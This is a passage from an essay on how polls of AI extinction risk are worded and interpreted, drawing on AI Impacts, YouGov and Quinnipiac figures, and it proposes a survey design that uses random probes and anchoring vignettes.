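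One explanation is that the second version described a more specific scenario. A researcher who reads only "future AI advances" may think of recommendation systems, chatbots or nothing in particular, and answer 2%. If the question mentions a loss of control, the same researcher may find that scenario more plausible than the vague one. Similarly, more of YouGov's respondents were concerned about nuclear war ending humanity than about humanity ending for any reason. Another possibility is that some researchers took the loss of control for granted and estimated only how likely it would be to end in catastrophe. They would then be answering a different question from the other researchers, which would also raise the median.

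AI Impacts tested its questions in advance by having people explain aloud what they thought the questions meant as they took the survey, but it acknowledges that it still isn't clear which bad outcomes the experts had in mind. It added "disempowerment" to include futures in which people survive but have effectively lost everything. Some researchers wrote comments about risks other than extinction, and AI Impacts suspects that the word "extinction" brings different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does. A news story that shortens the result to a 5% "risk of extinction" therefore leaves out what some respondents were estimating.

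AI Impacts also asked the researchers how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Those who answered "very little" or "a little" had the same 5% median as everyone else. AI Impacts reasonably takes this as evidence that a few very worried researchers didn't inflate the result. But a 5% backed by a long argument and a 5% from someone who "can't remember thinking about this" count equally toward the median. Field concluded from his own survey that many AI experts have had little exposure to the main concepts of AI safety, so many of them may have no more of a mechanism in mind than a layperson does.

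People who work on AI risk full-time know the concepts, but they don't always agree on what the words cover. One survey of prominent researchers in AI safety and governance described five ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe and asked for the probability of each. The organisers had revised the questions in about ten test sessions, but several respondents still pointed out that the scenarios overlapped, so that one catastrophe could count under two of them. The organisers came to suspect that respondents had filled in the vague parts of the scenarios differently and had in effect answered different questions, which the probabilities alone would not have revealed. They later wished they had asked more open-ended questions, or perhaps conducted interviews instead.

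### What a headline number can still support

A large headline number is good evidence of general alarm. Whatever the 73% had in mind, they were asked about AI threatening human survival and didn't dismiss the idea. Some were being obliging, and "somewhat concerned" is a mild phrase, but the number wouldn't be that high if most people in the country thought AI was harmless.

The effect of mixed interpretations on trends is harder to judge. Howard Schuman, who invented the random probe, and his colleague Scott argued in 1987 that pollsters should give up on measuring opinions in absolute terms and look instead at changes over time and differences between groups. If a question is vague in the same way every year, the vagueness ought to cancel out when years are compared. Bishop and Mockabee (2011), in *Comparability of Measurement in Public Opinion Polls*, reply that this works only if the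 question keeps its meaning. Events can change what people think the same words refer to, and Bishop and Mockabee say the attacks of 11 September 2001 did this to questions about trust in government. They regard such a change as equivalent to rewording the question between polls. Since a big event shifts many people's interpretations in the same direction, the errors won't cancel out.

Their objection seems right, and the hospital example shows how the problem arises, but trends are still useful. When YouGov's figure rises by more than chance would produce and the wording hasn't changed, either what people picture or how much it worries them has changed. The trend doesn't show which, so it can't support a claim like "fear of rogue AI is growing".

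Bishop and Mockabee suggest a partial check for whether the meaning of a question in old polls has changed, which is to see whether its answers have become more or less closely correlated with answers to more specific questions. They point out that Americans' party loyalties have become more closely tied to whether they call themselves liberal or conservative, which suggests that the words "Democrat" and "Republican" have changed in meaning. YouGov could try this with AI, because its spring 2026 poll asked about job losses, deepfakes and harmful weapons as well as extinction. If worry about extinction became more closely tied to worry about weapons, but not to worry about jobs, people would probably have come to understand the extinction question as being about something more violent. This would be indirect evidence, since people who worry about one thing tend to worry about others.

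A headline number can't show that people believe in a particular route to catastrophe, for the reasons already given, or that they back a remedy aimed at one route, such as a law requiring companies to prove that they can shut down any AI system they run. A politician who cited the 73% in support of such a law would be counting people who may want something else. They might support the law, but finding out would require asking them about it.

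Pollsters also ask about remedies, and those results are more useful. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Because that figure is so high, the overlap formula gives a fairly strong result. Of every 100 respondents, at least 19 of the 33 who put agents first must support the standards (33 + 86 − 100), as must at least 38 of the 52 who put misuse first. So a majority of each group supports the standards, whatever each person pictured.

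Respondents can also interpret proposed remedies differently. In one poll, 91% thought it important to establish "guardrails" for AI. One respondent could take this to mean checks on who may use a powerful model, and another could take it to mean limits on replacing staff. The 91% shows that hardly anyone wants AI left entirely alone, but a legislator can learn very little from it about what to write into law.

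### Worry without a mechanism

However, a voter can have a real worry about an AI disaster without knowing how AI would cause it. Most people who live near a nuclear power station couldn't explain how a reactor melts down, but few people would say this makes their concern meaningless. They know that the station's operators take precautions and that accidents have happened at other plants. Someone who has heard AI company leaders warn of extinction is in a similar position.

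The AI Impacts survey prompted an argument about this. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it. He objected that the survey emphasised speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered that the different concerns "all add together" into a reason to be careful.

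Grace's answer is sound for one person's estimate of the risk. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 3% chance that misuse will wipe out humanity, a 2% chance that a misaligned agent will and a 1% chance that something nobody has thought of will. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99), or nearly 6%. She is right to worry about the 6% even if she can't say which of the three would happen, and she would understate the danger if she counted only one.

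Adding up different people's concerns shows how many people are worried, not how worried each of them is or whether they agree. If a third of the public fears criminals, a third fears robots and a third fears unemployment, everyone is worried, but about different things. It also makes sense to add concerns only if they lead to the same outcome. Misuse and a misaligned agent could both kill everybody, so they can both count towards a total for extinction. The bookkeeper who fears unemployment isn't predicting any deaths, so her answer doesn't belong in that total, however justified her worry may be.

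So the reply is a better defense of the respondents than of the headlines. A general worry is a fair reason for a general demand, such as that companies slow down or accept independent checks. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. People can sensibly want either without a theory of what might go wrong. They do need one to choose between a shutdown law and a limit on who can use the models, but a voter without one may be happy to leave that choice to specialists. A pollster could find out by including "leave it to specialists" among the answers.

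### A better set of questions

Methods already exist for distinguishing what different respondents have in mind, and a single online poll of about 2,000 people could combine them. The wordings below are only suggestions.

| Order | Who answers | Question | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | How likely is it that AI will lead to the death of every human being? | A headline number that excludes figurative readings |
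| 2 | A random 600, whatever they answered | What, if anything, did you have in mind as the way this could happen? | How common each picture is, and how worried the people who have it are |
| 3 | Everyone, in random order | How likely is it that people will deliberately use AI to kill every human being? How likely is it that an AI system will do so against the wishes of the people running it? | Belief in each route |
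| 4 | Everyone | Do you support or oppose each of these specific laws? | Backing for remedies |

The first question defines the outcome but not how it happens, so it shouldn't push anyone towards a particular scenario. A pollster with a long-running series could put the old wording to a random half of the sample and the new wording to the rest. That would continue the trend and show how much figurative readings had been adding to the percentage. The New York Fed's partners similarly ran their two inflation questions side by side.

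The random probe comes second so that later questions can't influence what people say in response to it. Smith (1988), in *Random Probes of GSS Questions*, describes how the General Social Survey, a large American survey, used the method on 25 questions in 1984, with about 55 to 65 people explaining their answer to each one. Coders then tried to guess the original answers from the explanations alone, and were right 87% of the time. This suggests that people have reasons for their answers, but it doesn't test whether people who give the same answer have the same reasons. A coder could correctly guess that the postman, the bookkeeper, the nurse and the programmer had all said they saw a risk, even though each was talking about something different.

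The 1984 answers also show why the probe should include people who aren't worried. The survey asked whether people were afraid to walk alone at night near their homes. One person who was afraid explained that the area was "very quiet", with few people on the street, but one who wasn't afraid also called the neighbourhood very quiet. Someone who read only the frightened person's explanation would think that quiet streets frighten people.

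Sixty people per question is too few for this purpose. If 15% of them described a misaligned agent, the margin of error would be about nine points either way. With 600 people, it would be about three. About 90 of those 600 would have given that answer, and the share of them who are concerned would still be uncertain by about ten points. The poll would therefore measure how many people picture a misaligned agent much more precisely than how many of those people are concerned. The coders would also need a category for people who had no mechanism in mind.

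Asking people to explain an answer might change how they respond to the rest of the poll, but the 1,400 people who skip the second question provide a comparison. If the two groups' answers to the third question differed by more than about five points, the second question would probably be the cause, and the pollster could rely on the answers from the 1,400 instead.

The third step also detects the inconsistency that AI Impacts found among researchers, because the same person rates the likelihood of extinction in general and then of each route to it. AI Impacts gave the different versions to different people, so nobody can tell which of them would have contradicted themselves. Anyone who rates a route as likelier than extinction in general has either changed their mind or only then thought of something definite. The share of people who do this would be a useful measure of how vague the first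 question was to them.

None of these steps makes answers such as "somewhat likely" less vague. Bishop and Mockabee mention a technique that might help, the anchoring vignette, in which respondents rate an invented person on the same scale they use for themselves. A pollster could describe a woman who puts the chance of AI killing everybody at one in fifty, and ask respondents whether she thinks it "very likely", "somewhat likely" or "not very likely". A respondent who chooses "somewhat likely" applies that phrase to chances as low as one in fifty, and the pollster can take that into account when interpreting their other answers.
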